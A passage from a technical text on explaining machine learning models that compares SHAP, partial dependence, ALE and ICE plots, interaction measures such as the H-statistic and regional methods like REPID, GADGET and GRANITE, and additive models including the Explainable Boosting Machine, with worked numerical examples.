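A SHAP dependence plot has one dot for each row of data. The dot's horizontal position is the feature's value in that row, and its vertical position is the feature's Shapley value, which is the feature's share of the gap between that row's prediction and the average prediction.

To calculate the share, we hide all of the row's features, then reveal them one at a time, each time averaging f over the features still hidden. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from revealing it, over all possible orders. For the patient from the previous section who smokes and has high blood pressure, in the version with four equally common kinds of patient, revealing smoking first raises the average prediction from 30 to 40. Revealing it after blood pressure raises the average from 45 to 60. The Shapley value of smoking for this patient is the average of these two increases,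 10 and 15, which is 12.5. For a smoker with normal blood pressure, the increases are 10 and 5, so the Shapley value is 7.5.

The two smokers therefore appear at the same horizontal position but at different heights. Such vertical spread means that the feature interacts with others if the averaging is marginal, but it can also come from correlation alone if the averaging is conditional.

The exact calculation takes a lot of computing because it needs an average for every set of features. With 10 features and 1,000 rows, marginal averaging takes about a million predictions for each dot. Software therefore samples the sets or uses shortcuts for particular models, such as trees.

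### One function under every rule

The differences between the rules are clearest when the features are perfectly correlated. Let f = x₁ × x₂, where x₂ equals x₁ in every row and both are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

- Partial dependence sets x₁ to v in every row and leaves x₂ alone. Since x₂ averages 0.5, the curve is 0.5 × v.
- An ICE curve for a row with x₂ = c is the straight line c × v. The curves fan out from zero, and partial dependence runs through the middle of the fan.
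- The plain conditional mean uses only rows where x₁ is v. In those rows x₂ is also v, so the curve is v².
- ALE measures the slope for x₁ in rows where x₁ is v. That slope is x₂, which is v there. Adding up the slopes from 0 gives v²/2.
- The Shapley value of x₁ is v²/2 − 1/6. The two features play identical roles, so they share the gap between the prediction v² and the average prediction 1/3 equally. The centred ALE curve is also v²/2 − 1/6.

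Five rows are enough to check the ALE result by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ both take the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with five intervals of width 0.2. Each interval contains one row, and its step is 0.2 × x₂, so the steps are 0.02, 0.06, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.18. The ALE column below shows their running total before centring.

| x₁ | Partial dependence | ALE | Conditional mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
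| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Between 0.8 and 1.0 the conditional mean rises by 0.36. Rows in this range have an average x₂ of 0.9, so raising x₁ alone by 0.2 would raise their predictions by only 0.18. The other 0.18 comes from x₂, which rises along with x₁. The conditional mean describes how predictions differ between rows, so the effect it shows for x₁ includes the effect of x₂, just as the effect it showed for smoking included the effect of blood pressure.

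ALE correctly gives 0.18 for the rows in that range, while partial dependence correctly gives 0.10 for the average over all rows, most of which have a smaller x₂.

The ALE curve can still mislead. It bends upwards because x₂ is larger in rows where x₁ is larger, although for any single row the prediction rises in a straight line with x₁. Apley examined the same product with two correlated features that range over positive and negative values, and found that partial dependence was flat while ALE was a parabola. He thought one could argue that the parabola was more revealing, but he called the debate "largely academic", since nobody should read main effects alone when there is a strong interaction. In the product example, only the fan of ICE curves shows the role of x₂.

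### Predictions for rows that never occur

With the five rows above and a grid of the same five values, partial dependence runs the model on 25 combinations of x₁ and x₂, only 5 of which appear in the data. The other 20 caused no problem in the example because f was a known formula, but a trained model can be as unreliable on them as on the ten-room house of 30 square metres.

Suppose a second model also returns x₁ × x₂, but adds 1 whenever the two features differ by more than 0.5. No real row has such a difference, so the two models agree on all the data, and an accuracy test on similar data couldn't distinguish them. The first model's partial dependence is a straight line from 0 to 0.5. The second model's falls from 0.5 to 0.25 at the middle of the range and then climbs to 1, showing a V-shaped effect that doesn't occur in any real row. The ALE curve is the same for both models as long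 as the intervals are narrower than 0.5, because ALE moves each row only to the edges of its own interval.

Apley found the same problem in trained models. He generated 200 rows in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal, with the target x₁ + x₂², and fitted a tree with 100 leaves. The partial dependence was far too high at low values of x₁ because it included the tree's poor predictions for rows with a low x₁ and a high x₂. He then added noise to the target and trained neural networks on 50 new data sets. Asashiba and colleagues used the same design in the test described earlier. The networks explained about as much of the variance as the noise allowed. Their ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

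In *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019), Hooker and Mentch explained why the errors take different forms in different models. Zhou joined them for a later version, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. They simulated a target that depends only on x₁, with an irrelevant x₂ strongly correlated with it. A random forest learned this correctly where there were data. But when x₁ is high and x₂ is low, each tree has to use a leaf that extends from the nearest data. In some trees those data are rows where both features are high, and in others they are rows where both are low. The forest averages the two, so its predictions change with x₂, and x₂ appears to matter. The predictions of 100 neural networks trained on similar data varied more from one network to another with distance from the data, but showed no such consistent bias.

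Extrapolation misleads only when the features are correlated and the model is flexible. Hooker and Mentch prove that marginal averaging recovers a feature's fitted weight in every linear model, however correlated the features are, as the house-price formula illustrated.

Extrapolation also distorts permutation importance. Hooker and Mentch note that in a model with pregnancy and gender as features, shuffling would produce pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In one of their simulations, random forests and neural networks ranked two correlated features above three others with the same true weight. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the flaw to extrapolation, and proposes conditional importance measures and restricted designs for ALE plots. The choice of measure can change the ranking because marginal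 and conditional scores often differ drastically when features are highly correlated, according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025).

An ICE plot can show where extrapolation begins. Goldstein and colleagues mark each row's actual feature value with a dot on its curve. Hooker and Mentch draw a curve as a solid line only where the value is plausible given the row's other features, which requires estimating how the features occur together. They advise against averaging only the solid parts. In the product example, that average would be close to v², the conditional mean, and would again attribute x₂'s effect to x₁.

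Extrapolation does not always distort a partial dependence plot. In Apley's census example, the partial dependence and ALE plots were nearly identical. Comparing the two is a check that takes little computation for a small model. If they differ, the cause may be extrapolation or an interaction between correlated features, as in the product example, where the model was exactly right everywhere.

### Grid, intervals and scale

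An evenly spaced grid can place many points where data are scarce. Placing the grid points at quantiles avoids this, since about the same number of rows then fall between neighbouring points. Tick marks along the axis, such as those Goldstein and colleagues draw at every tenth of the data, show where rows are scarce.

The number of intervals in ALE is a compromise. Narrow intervals contain few rows, so their averages are noisy, while wide intervals hide detail and move rows further from their real values. With a single interval, ALE would move every row from the lowest value to the highest, as partial dependence does at the two ends of its grid, and would lose its protection against extrapolation. Apley used 500 intervals for the census data, with about 60 people in each. The rule-based prediction method in *BRP-GABLE* (2026) used 20 intervals based on quantiles.

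As with functional ANOVA, the analyst has to state the scale of the output. The curves in *BRP-GABLE* show contributions to the logarithm of a relative hazard, a measure of risk over time, and Apley's curves show log-odds. A straight line on either scale becomes a curve when converted to probabilities.

### How large the errors are

An effect curve is an estimate that would change with a different sample. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) divides the curve's error into four parts. Model bias is the systematic error of the trained models, and model variance is how much they vary from one training set to another. Estimation bias and estimation variance come from calculating the curve with a limited number of rows.

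The estimation variance of partial dependence at a given value is the variance of the ICE curves there, divided by n. After centring, this variance is zero if the feature has no interactions, because all the ICE curves then have the same shape. For ALE, the corresponding variance grows roughly with K/n, because each step uses only the rows in one interval. Empty intervals also add bias.

These results bear on which data to use for drawing effect curves. Some analysts use the training data because it has more rows, while others prefer held-out data in case the model has overfitted. Heiß and colleagues compared the options in simulations with known true effects. With 1,250 rows, they either trained the model and drew the curve on all of them, or trained on 1,000 and drew the curve on the other 250. They also tried five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models, draws each model's curve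 on the fifth of the data it did not see, and averages the curves. The table gives the variance for one feature of a boosted tree model. The true curve spans about 7 units.

| Curve and model | Training data | Held-out data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, well-tuned | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| ALE, well-tuned | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
| Partial dependence, overfitted | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.046 |
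| ALE, overfitted | 1.025 | 4.660 | 0.657 |

Held-out data gave the worst results in every row, especially for ALE, whose grid of 100 points left only two or three held-out observations per interval. A variance of 4.66 means a typical deviation of more than 2 units, enough to make a curve that spans 7 units hard to read. Training data introduced no noticeable extra bias, even for overfitted models. Heiß and colleagues conclude that training data is safe to use in practice, and that cross-validation is a good alternative when a model may have overfitted.

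More data made both curves more accurate. For the well-tuned model, increasing the rows from 1,250 to 10,000 lowered the mean squared error on held-out data from 0.042 to 0.008 for partial dependence and from 0.141 to 0.017 for ALE.

The features in that simulation were independent. In another, where two features had a correlation of 0.9, ALE became the more accurate method. With the larger sample, its error for the well-tuned boosted trees fell from 0.047 to 0.005, while that of partial dependence fell only from 0.301 to 0.180. Nearly all of the 0.180 was bias, probably caused by extrapolation, since the trees had few rows with unusual combinations of feature values to learn from. A well-tuned additive model with smooth curves and pair terms, which suits the simulated formula, had a partial dependence error of only 0.009 even with the smaller sample. An overfitted version had a partial dependence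 error of 0.225 with 10,000 rows, almost all of it variance, compared with 0.002 for ALE. The trees thus erred in a consistent direction, much like Hooker and Mentch's forests, while the overfitted smooth model erred erratically, much like their networks.

Heiß and colleagues compared each estimated curve with the true version of the same curve, so their results measure how accurately an analyst can estimate a curve but don't establish which curve to use. They tested only two types of model on data with few features.

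### Which curve to draw

| Conditions | Curve | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Features nearly independent | Partial dependence, with a sample of ICE curves | Simple to explain, and stable with few rows |
| Features correlated and model flexible | ALE | Keeps each row close to its real values |
| Average curve flat, or interactions suspected | Centred ICE | Shows effects that cancel in the average |
| Many rows, or a slow model | ALE | Takes 2n predictions instead of K × n |
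| Few rows and correlated features | ALE with fewer intervals, on training data or with cross-validation | Avoids nearly empty intervals |
| Categories without a natural order | Partial dependence | ALE needs neighbouring values to step between |
| Shapley values already calculated | SHAP dependence plot | Shows each row's contribution and its spread |
| Interest in how predictions differ between real groups | Conditional mean | Includes the work of correlated features, so it does not isolate one feature's effect |

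## Finding interactions and dividing the data where effects differ

An effect curve can be flat even when the feature changes every prediction. The interaction described earlier that leaves X₁ with no main effect comes from a four-feature model that Herbinger and colleagues use in *GRANITE*:

f = 3·X₁·X₂ + X₃ + 2·X₄

X₂ is +1 in half of the rows and −1 in the other half. It is independent of X₁, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. X₁ has a slope of +3 where X₂ is +1 and −3 where X₂ is −1, so its partial dependence is zero everywhere. The ALE curve is flat too, since each interval holds about equal numbers of both kinds of row. Both curves correctly show an average effect of zero, but the slope in every row is either +3 or −3.

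Two curves, one for each value of X₂, would solve the problem. But the analyst doesn't know the formula of a trained model, so they have to find out whether the effects differ, which feature is responsible, and where to divide the data.

### Heterogeneity as a variance

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, one per row, would show the problem here immediately, because half rise and half fall. When interactions are more complicated, the analyst needs a number to measure how much the curves differ. This number, called heterogeneity, is the squared distance between each ICE curve and the mean curve, averaged over all rows and the feature's values.

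Each curve must first be centred by subtracting its own average. Otherwise a row with a high X₄ would have a high curve for X₁, and the difference in height would count as heterogeneity although X₄ and X₁ do not interact. After centring, every curve for X₁ is either 3·X₁ or −3·X₁. The mean curve is zero, so the squared distance is 9·X₁², which averages 9. The heterogeneity of X₂ is also 9, because the interaction involves both features. It is zero for X₃ and X₄, even though X₄ has a strong effect. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) proved in *REPID* that, in general, a feature's main effect cancels out of the measure and only its interactions remain.

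### The H-statistic

Heterogeneity shows that X₁ interacts with something, but not with what. An older measure, the H-statistic, tests a particular pair. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, started from the fact that if two features do not interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of their separate ones. The statistic is the share of the joint variation that the sum misses:

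H²(j, k) = sum over rows of [PD(j, k) − PD(j) − PD(k)]² / sum over rows of PD(j, k)²

Here each partial dependence function is centred to average zero. For the four equally common patients in the smoking example, the numerator averages 25 and the denominator 350, so H² is 0.07. A second version of the statistic tests whether a feature interacts with any of the others, and a third tests whether three features interact jointly. Friedman and Popescu suggest first finding which features interact at all, then which features those interact with, and then any three-way interactions.

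H² can be large even when an interaction barely affects predictions, because its denominator is the variance of the two features' joint partial dependence. In the model above, X₁ and X₂ have no main effects, so their joint partial dependence consists entirely of the interaction and H² is 1. It would still be 1 if the weight on X₁·X₂ were 0.01 instead of 3. Friedman and Popescu recognised this problem and suggested dividing by the variance of the whole prediction when only influential interactions are of interest. That gives 9/22, or 0.41, for a weight of 3 and less than 0.00001 for a weight of 0.01.

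The problem also appears in experiments. In the REPID paper, Herbinger and colleagues simulated data in which x₂ interacted equally strongly with x₁ and x₃. When they shrank the main effect of x₁ to a tenth of its size, H rose for x₁, although the interaction had not changed. In another setting with small main effects, H was close to 1 for both pairs, although one interaction was twice as strong as the other. Greenwell and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, found a worse result with boosted trees, where H missed the true interaction and was highest for two pairs of features that played no part in generating the data. Small denominators are a likely reason, since dividing by a number near zero magnifies noise. Greenwell and colleagues proposed another index, which identified the right pair in that test. But Herbinger and colleagues showed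 that this index has the opposite bias, because it grows with the main effects.

H also has no natural threshold for a high value. A trained model picks up some accidental interactions, so H is rarely exactly zero. Friedman and Popescu therefore calculated the values H takes when no interaction exists. They fitted an additive model to the data, added its errors back to its predictions in shuffled order, and used the result as a new target. This target keeps the main effects but has no interactions. They then retrained the full model on it, recomputed H, and repeated the procedure ten times. On simulated data with 5,000 rows and 100 features, of which eight mattered, comparing H with these reference values correctly identified one three-way and one two-way interaction.

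Correlated features can lead a model to include interactions that don't exist in the world. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal in every row, then x₁² and x₁·x₂ give nearly the same predictions, and a learning algorithm could learn either one, though only x₁·x₂ contains an interaction. Friedman and Popescu's remedy, which works only for tree-based models, is to favour splits on features already used in the same branch, so that fewer features are combined.

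### Splitting the data with a tree

A tree can find the responsible feature and divide the data at the same time. The procedure for one feature of interest is as follows:

1. Compute the heterogeneity of its centred ICE curves over all rows.
2. Choose another feature and a cut-off, and divide the rows into two groups.
3. Compute the heterogeneity within each group and combine the two results, weighted by the number of rows.
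4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every candidate feature and cut-off, and keep the split with the lowest heterogeneity.
5. Split each group again in the same way until a stopping rule applies.
6. Draw a partial dependence curve for each final group, using only its own rows.

The final groups are called regions, and their curves are called regional effects. A typical stopping rule limits the depth of the tree, sets a minimum number of rows per region, and requires each split to achieve at least some fraction, such as 15%, of the previous split's improvement.

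The calculation for the four-feature model shows how the choice works. Assuming X₁ is normally distributed, the table gives the total heterogeneity of X₁ and X₂, the only features that have any.

| Split | Heterogeneity of X₁ | Heterogeneity of X₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| X₃ or X₄ at 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| X₁ at 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| X₂ at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best split is on X₂, which produces the two correct curves, 3·X₁ and −3·X₁. Splitting on X₁ removes 64% of the total heterogeneity, but among the rows with a positive X₁, half of the curves still rise and half still fall, so their average is still flat. Heterogeneity drops only because each curve now covers a shorter range. A large percentage reduction is therefore not enough to show that the regional curves are representative, and the analyst should also plot the ICE curves of each region.

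### One tree per feature, or one for all

REPID grows a separate tree for each feature of interest. The tree's splits define the regions, so the rules describing them don't overlap. An earlier method, VINE, grouped ICE curves by the similarity of their slopes and then searched for a rule to describe each group. Herbinger and colleagues found that this could put quite different curves in one group and produce overlapping rules for different groups.

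In a simulated test of REPID, the slope of x₂ depended strongly on x₃ and more weakly on x₁. The tree for x₂ split first on x₃, which removed 83.5% of the heterogeneity, and then on x₁, which removed 14%. These percentages also rank the interactions, and unlike H, they do not change with the size of the main effects. In a harder simulation, x₂ interacted with five of nine other features. REPID identified only true interactions, while H usually missed one of them in an additive model, possibly because the feature interacting with x₂ had a large main effect.

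Herbinger and colleagues also applied REPID to a random forest that predicts which passengers survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. On average, the predicted chance of survival falls with age until about 20 and then levels off, but the curves differ between regions. For men in the middle and lower classes, the chance drops steeply from infancy to between 20 and 30. For women who travelled in the upper or middle class or paid a high fare, it is high at every age. Sex accounted for 28% of the heterogeneity, passenger class for 17% and fare for 13%. Dividing the data into the final regions removed 64% of the heterogeneity, so over a third of the variation between passengers remains within them.

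With one tree per feature, ten features could divide the data in ten different ways, and a reader could not combine their curves into one account. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) therefore proposes GADGET, which grows one shared tree. At each step, it picks the split that most reduces the total heterogeneity across all chosen features. If the tree can split on every feature involved in the interactions, enough splits will remove all heterogeneity. Within each region, the joint effect of the chosen features is then the sum of their separate curves, as in an additive model.

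GADGET also works with ALE and SHAP dependence plots. For ALE, it measures how much the prediction differences vary among the rows in an interval. For SHAP, it measures how far the Shapley values lie from a smooth curve drawn through them.

Two applications show the benefit of shared regions. In a random forest that predicts hourly bike rentals, one split between working days and other days removed 88% of the heterogeneity of the two features involved. On working days the ALE curve for the hour peaks at commuting times and dips around noon and in the afternoon, while on other days the pattern is reversed. The second application modeled the risk categories that the COMPAS score assigned to 3,373 defendants. GADGET formed four regions by age and number of prior crimes, which removed 86% of the heterogeneity. Ethnicity and gender made little difference to the predicted risk on average, but more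 for defendants over 32 with more than four prior crimes and for younger defendants with few prior crimes. Herbinger and colleagues caution that their model only imitates the scores, so the results do not describe the commercial system.

Searching all features for splits is slow when there are many, and the tree may split on accidental interactions. Herbinger and colleagues first select features with a permutation procedure called PINT. It shuffles the target, retrains the model and measures each feature's heterogeneity, typically repeating this 100 or 200 times. A feature is selected if its heterogeneity in the real model exceeds 95% of its shuffled results. In one test, the target contained an interaction between x₁ and x₂, and x₃ was a noisy copy of x₂. PINT excluded x₃ every time, whereas GADGET without PINT also split on it. For a spam filter with 57 features, a simpler selection step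 followed by PINT left 12 features to plot, and splitting the data into five regions removed 67% of their heterogeneity.

PINT is cruder than Friedman and Popescu's reference distribution in that shuffling the target destroys the main effects along with the interactions, leaving the retrained models with neither to learn. Herbinger and colleagues therefore call PINT a detection procedure instead of a formal test, and they give an example with strongly dependent features in which it can falsely detect interactions too often. PINT can also leave out a useful splitting feature. In the bike model it excluded temperature, but when the researchers added temperature by hand, the tree used it to split the working days and reduced the heterogeneity of the hour's effect by a further 15%.

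### Why methods contradict each other

Interactions also explain many of the disagreements between explanation methods. For a row with X₁ = 2 and X₂ = +1, the term 3·X₁·X₂ contributes 6 to the prediction. Partial dependence gives X₁ an effect of 0, its Shapley value is 3, and its centred ICE curve is at 6. All three numbers are correct for this model and row.

The main theorem in *GRANITE* explains such differences. It compares two methods that average over the other features in the same way. Each method gives a feature its entire main effect plus a fraction of every interaction it takes part in. For partial dependence, the fraction is zero. Shapley values divide an interaction equally among its features, so the fraction is a half for two features and a third for three. ICE curves and permutation importance include the whole interaction. Subtracting one method's result from the other's cancels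 the main effect and leaves the sum of the feature's interactions, each multiplied by the difference between the two fractions. If a feature has no interactions, both methods therefore give the same result for it.

A related theorem covers methods that treat interactions the same way but average differently. Any difference between their results comes entirely from the gap between the marginal and conditional distributions of the other features, so it disappears if the features are independent. In the four-feature model, for example, X₄ is normally distributed around X₃, which is +1 or −1. Marginal averaging gives X₄ = 1 an effect of 2, the weight times the value. Conditional averaging gives 2.76, because 88% of the rows with X₄ near 1 also have X₃ = +1, which adds 0.76.

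Dependence between features can reverse a judgement of importance. In a gradient boosting model of the bike rentals, Herbinger and colleagues found that permutation importance ranked "working day" second of ten features, while conditional permutation importance, which shuffles a feature only among rows that are alike in the others, gave it no importance. The data also include the day of the week and whether the day is a holiday, which together determine whether it is a working day. The model relies on the feature, but a model trained without it could do just as well. The two methods measure different things, and an analyst who reported only one could easily mislead a reader.

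*GRANITE* traces all disagreement between explanations to interactions and dependence, partly because Herbinger and colleagues count two explanations as disagreeing only if they differ in how they handle one or the other. They set aside differences between local and global explanations. Errors from estimating a curve with few rows would need separate attention. Analysts should also state how they have decomposed f, as *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) advises.

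### Do regions bring agreement?

The GRANITE method turns the theorems into a rule for splitting the data. The analyst chooses two explanation methods, and the tree makes the split that most reduces the difference between their explanations. With ICE and partial dependence, this is the same rule that REPID and GADGET use.

| | REPID | GADGET | GRANITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | One per feature | One shared tree | One shared tree |
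| Each split reduces | Spread of ICE curves | Spread of ICE curves, ALE differences or Shapley values | Difference between two chosen methods |
| Can target dependence between features | No | No | Yes |
| Works on effects or importance | Effects | Effects | Both |
| Can leave pair interactions intact | No | No | Yes |

In the four-feature model, the methods agree fully once the data is split on both X₂ and X₃. Where both are +1, the function is 3·X₁ + 1 + 2·X₄, which has no interactions, and X₁ and X₄ are independent there. Every method then gives X₁ a slope of 3 and X₄ a slope of 2.

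Herbinger and colleagues measured the disagreement on the bike data with boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest. They grew the regions on training rows and measured how much disagreement remained on test rows, as a percentage of the disagreement without regions. The table shows the range across the three models.

| Methods compared | One level of splits | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
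| ICE and partial dependence | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Permutation importance, with and without interactions | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Conditional mean and partial dependence | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Conditional and ordinary permutation importance | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

The reductions are large and hold on new rows, so they are not a result of overfitting. But they come from one data set, and the experiment measures the same quantity that GRANITE minimises. It shows that the algorithm works as designed, but not whether readers understand the model better.

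Some of the agreement also arises because splitting on a feature can stop it from varying within a region. In the region where X₂ and X₃ are both +1, neither feature varies, so every method gives both an effect of zero. Yet X₂ determines whether X₁ raises or lowers the prediction, and the average prediction is 3 in the regions with X₃ = +1 and −3 in the others. Similarly, after GRANITE split on "working day" in the bike model, both kinds of permutation importance gave it no importance within the regions. Herbinger and colleagues point out that the feature still matters because it changes how the model behaves. If each region contained only one row, the methods would agree perfectly but wouldn't explain anything. A regional explanation therefore has to include the tree and the average prediction in each region as well as the curves.

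*Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), on explanations of text summarization models, cites an argument that agreement between methods may not be enough to establish that they are valid. For instance, two methods based on marginal averaging can agree closely while both include the same unreliable predictions for impossible rows. The paper also cites a finding that experts use arbitrary rules of thumb to choose between conflicting explanations, so a principled way to resolve conflicts would be useful.

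### Too many regions

Regions work well for effects that change abruptly, as the effect of the hour does between working days and weekends, but a smooth interaction has no natural boundary. Suppose f = x₁ × x₂, with both features independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The slope of f with respect to x₁ is x₂, so it takes every value from 0 to 1. Dividing the range of x₂ into k equal parts leaves 1/k² of the heterogeneity, or 25% with two regions, 6% with four and 1.6% with eight. These figures are better than those for ICE and partial dependence in the bike model, but with eight regions the reader would have to compare eight lines of different slopes to recover the short formula x₁ × x₂.

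Herbinger and colleagues met this problem with a neural network that uses eight joint angles to predict how far the tip of a robot arm is from a target. GRANITE returned eight regions, which meant 64 curves. They then had it reduce only interactions of three or more features, leaving pairs alone because a reader can still view a pair as a surface. With only four regions, the pair effects described the model more faithfully. In the plots, the interaction between two of the joints had opposite signs in two of the regions. In the other two, the methods still disagreed strongly about that pair. Herbinger and colleagues say that how to decide which pairs to leave intact is an unsolved problem.

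### Unstable splits

Small changes in the data can change a tree's early splits, and every later split depends on them. Correlated features make this worse. In a test of GADGET, Herbinger and colleagues simulated a target that rises with x₁ when x₃ is positive and falls with x₁ when x₃ is negative, so the correct split is on x₃ at 0. At correlations of up to 0.7 between x₁ and x₃, every version of the method chose x₃ in all 30 repetitions. At 0.9, with a neural network, the version based on ALE still chose x₃ every time, but the version based on partial dependence split first on x₁ in 30% of the repetitions, and its cut-offs varied more.

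This qualifies the REPID paper's proof that correlation between the feature of interest and the others does not influence the splitting. The proof concerns the formula for heterogeneity, and the supporting experiment used a linear model with exactly the right terms, which extrapolates correctly. A flexible network can make errors on rows with impossible feature combinations, and those errors affect the ICE curves and then the splits. In the GADGET test, when the model was additive with the right terms, the splitting used the wrong feature in only one of 30 repetitions at the same correlation.

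ALE, however, tends to split the data too often. In a simulation with five true regions, the median number of regions found was five with partial dependence but seven with ALE for boosted trees, and nine with ALE for a random forest. The regions are also specific to one trained model. Another model with similar accuracy may have learned different interactions and so produce different regions, a problem Herbinger and colleagues leave to future work.

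### Interactions of many features

The five true regions in that simulation came from interactions of up to four features. They were hard to find using Shapley values, which divide an interaction among its features and so give each one only a small share. The tree usually stopped at two regions unless Herbinger and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values after each split, which raised the median to the correct five. Recalculating helps because once a split has fixed one feature, a three-way interaction becomes a two-way one and each remaining feature gets a larger share, but it can take a lot of computing.

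Choosing one split at a time can also miss an interaction. Suppose f = x₁ × x₂ × x₃, where each feature is independently +1 or −1. The slope of x₁ is x₂ × x₃, which is +1 in half of the rows and stays +1 in half of the rows on each side of a split on x₂ or x₃. No single split lowers the heterogeneity of x₁'s effect, so a REPID tree for x₁ would stop immediately and return a flat curve. GADGET would continue, because splitting on x₂ removes the heterogeneity of x₂'s own effect. A second split on x₃ would then remove the rest.

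These methods also take more computing than a single effect plot. GRANITE finds its regions by combining each feature's value from every row with the remaining features of every other row, which takes about 10 million predictions for 10 features and 1,000 rows. Herbinger and colleagues therefore use samples of 1,000 to 2,000 rows, which may leave out a small group with an unusual effect. CALM, covered in the next section, instead builds the regions into the model itself.

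## Training a model whose parts are already separate

The methods so far start from a finished black box and search it for parts. With an additive model the analyst can skip that search. Its general formula is the sum of curves given earlier, with a link function g added:

g(average target) = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Each f is a shape function, and "average target" means the average outcome for rows with these feature values. The link function g connects that average to the sum. For a quantity such as a price, g usually leaves the average unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, g is usually the logit, the logarithm of the odds, which lets the sum take any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1. Hastie and Tibshirani introduced these models in the 1980s. Early versions often used splines, smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces.

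### Backfitting

The right curve for one feature depends on what the other curves already explain, so the algorithm cannot fit each one separately. Backfitting updates the curves, called shape functions, one at a time. It fits each curve to the residuals of the others, which are the differences between the target and the other curves' combined prediction, and repeats this until the curves stop changing (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*).

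We can illustrate this with the earlier patients with correlated conditions, treating the predictions given there as their true risks. The average risk is 33, and both curves start at zero.

Smokers have an average risk of 52, which is 19 above the overall average, so the smoking curve becomes +19 for smokers and −19 for non-smokers. Patients with high blood pressure have an average risk of 54, which is 21 above average. But 80% of them smoke, so the smoking curve already adds 0.8 × 19 − 0.2 × 19 = 11.4 to their average prediction, which leaves 9.6 for the blood pressure curve. The algorithm then refits the smoking curve, which shrinks because the blood pressure curve now accounts for part of smokers' extra risk.

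| Round | Smoking | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±19.0 | ±9.6 |
| 2 | ±13.2 | ±13.1 |
| 3 | ±11.2 | ±14.3 |
| Limit | ±10 | ±15 |

The rounds converge to the same pair of main effects that Hooker's split gave for these patients. In the first round, the smoking curve included some of the effect of blood pressure, which later rounds moved to the blood pressure curve. The finished model still makes errors because it has no interaction term. It predicts a risk of 28 for a patient who only smokes, whose true risk is 20, and 58 for a patient with both conditions, whose true risk is 60.

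### The Explainable Boosting Machine

The Explainable Boosting Machine, which Microsoft Research developed, builds its curves from small decision trees instead of splines. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe its main components. For a numerical target, training goes like this:

1. Divide the range of each numerical feature into bins. Jia and colleagues allowed up to 256 per feature. A shape function is then a list with one value per bin.
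2. Start with the average target as the prediction for every row, and compute the residuals.
3. Fit a shallow tree to the residuals, using only the first feature.
4. Multiply the tree's output by a small number, the learning rate, and add the result to that feature's list.
5. Recompute the residuals and do the same for the next feature. After the last feature, start again with the first, and continue for many rounds.
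6. Repeat the whole procedure on different subsamples of the rows, and average the resulting curves. This is called bagging.
7. Choose pairs of features, and fit a table for each pair to what the single-feature curves leave unexplained.

A tree that splits on only one feature cannot learn an interaction, so the model stays additive through thousands of small updates. The curves are step functions, so they can follow a sudden jump that a smooth spline would blur. Bagging makes the curves more stable because averaging partly cancels the random errors in the individual versions. After training, a prediction requires only looking up one value per feature and per pair and adding them.

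The low learning rate matters most when features are correlated. Suppose two features are identical in every row. With full-sized steps, the first would account for as much of the effect as it could, leaving nothing for the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first accounts for 10% of the residual, the second for 10% of the remaining 90%, and so on, until they have 53% and 47% of the effect. At 0.01 the split is almost even. Liyanage and Thayasivam write that updating one feature at a time mitigates the effects of collinearity, or strong correlation between features. But an even split is only a convention, because with concurvity, any other split would fit the data equally well.

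Settings can also change how much credit each feature gets. Liyanage and Thayasivam tuned a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random high earner above a random low earner. Better settings cut the training time from 240 seconds to 26 and left the AUC at 0.929. In another search, they also penalised settings that led the model to predict high earnings for different shares of men and women. The AUC was 0.928, but the average size of the contribution from sex fell from 0.44 to 0.14, and sex dropped from the fourth most important feature to the tenth. Liyanage and Thayasivam conclude that the model relies less on sex, but features correlated with sex may have taken over part of its effect, which the ranking would not show.

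The standard software uses a procedure called FAST for step 7. Eleven features form 55 pairs, and fitting a full table for each would be slow and leave too much to read. FAST ranks the pairs by how much each would reduce the error that remains after the main effects, and the analyst chooses how many of the highest-ranked pairs to keep. In the patient example, the mean squared error after backfitting is 16, and a four-cell table for smoking and blood pressure would remove all of it. FAST searches only for pairs, so it cannot find an interaction of three features.

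### From contributions to a probability

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, works through one prediction from a small additive model of survival on the *Titanic*. The model has a constant and three terms, each depending on two features. For one passenger they are:

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Constant | −0.010 |
| Class and sex | +0.005 |
| Age and class | −2.012 |
| Sex and number of siblings or spouses aboard | +0.097 |
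| Sum | −1.92 |

The sum is the logarithm of the odds of survival. To get a probability p, one reverses the logit:

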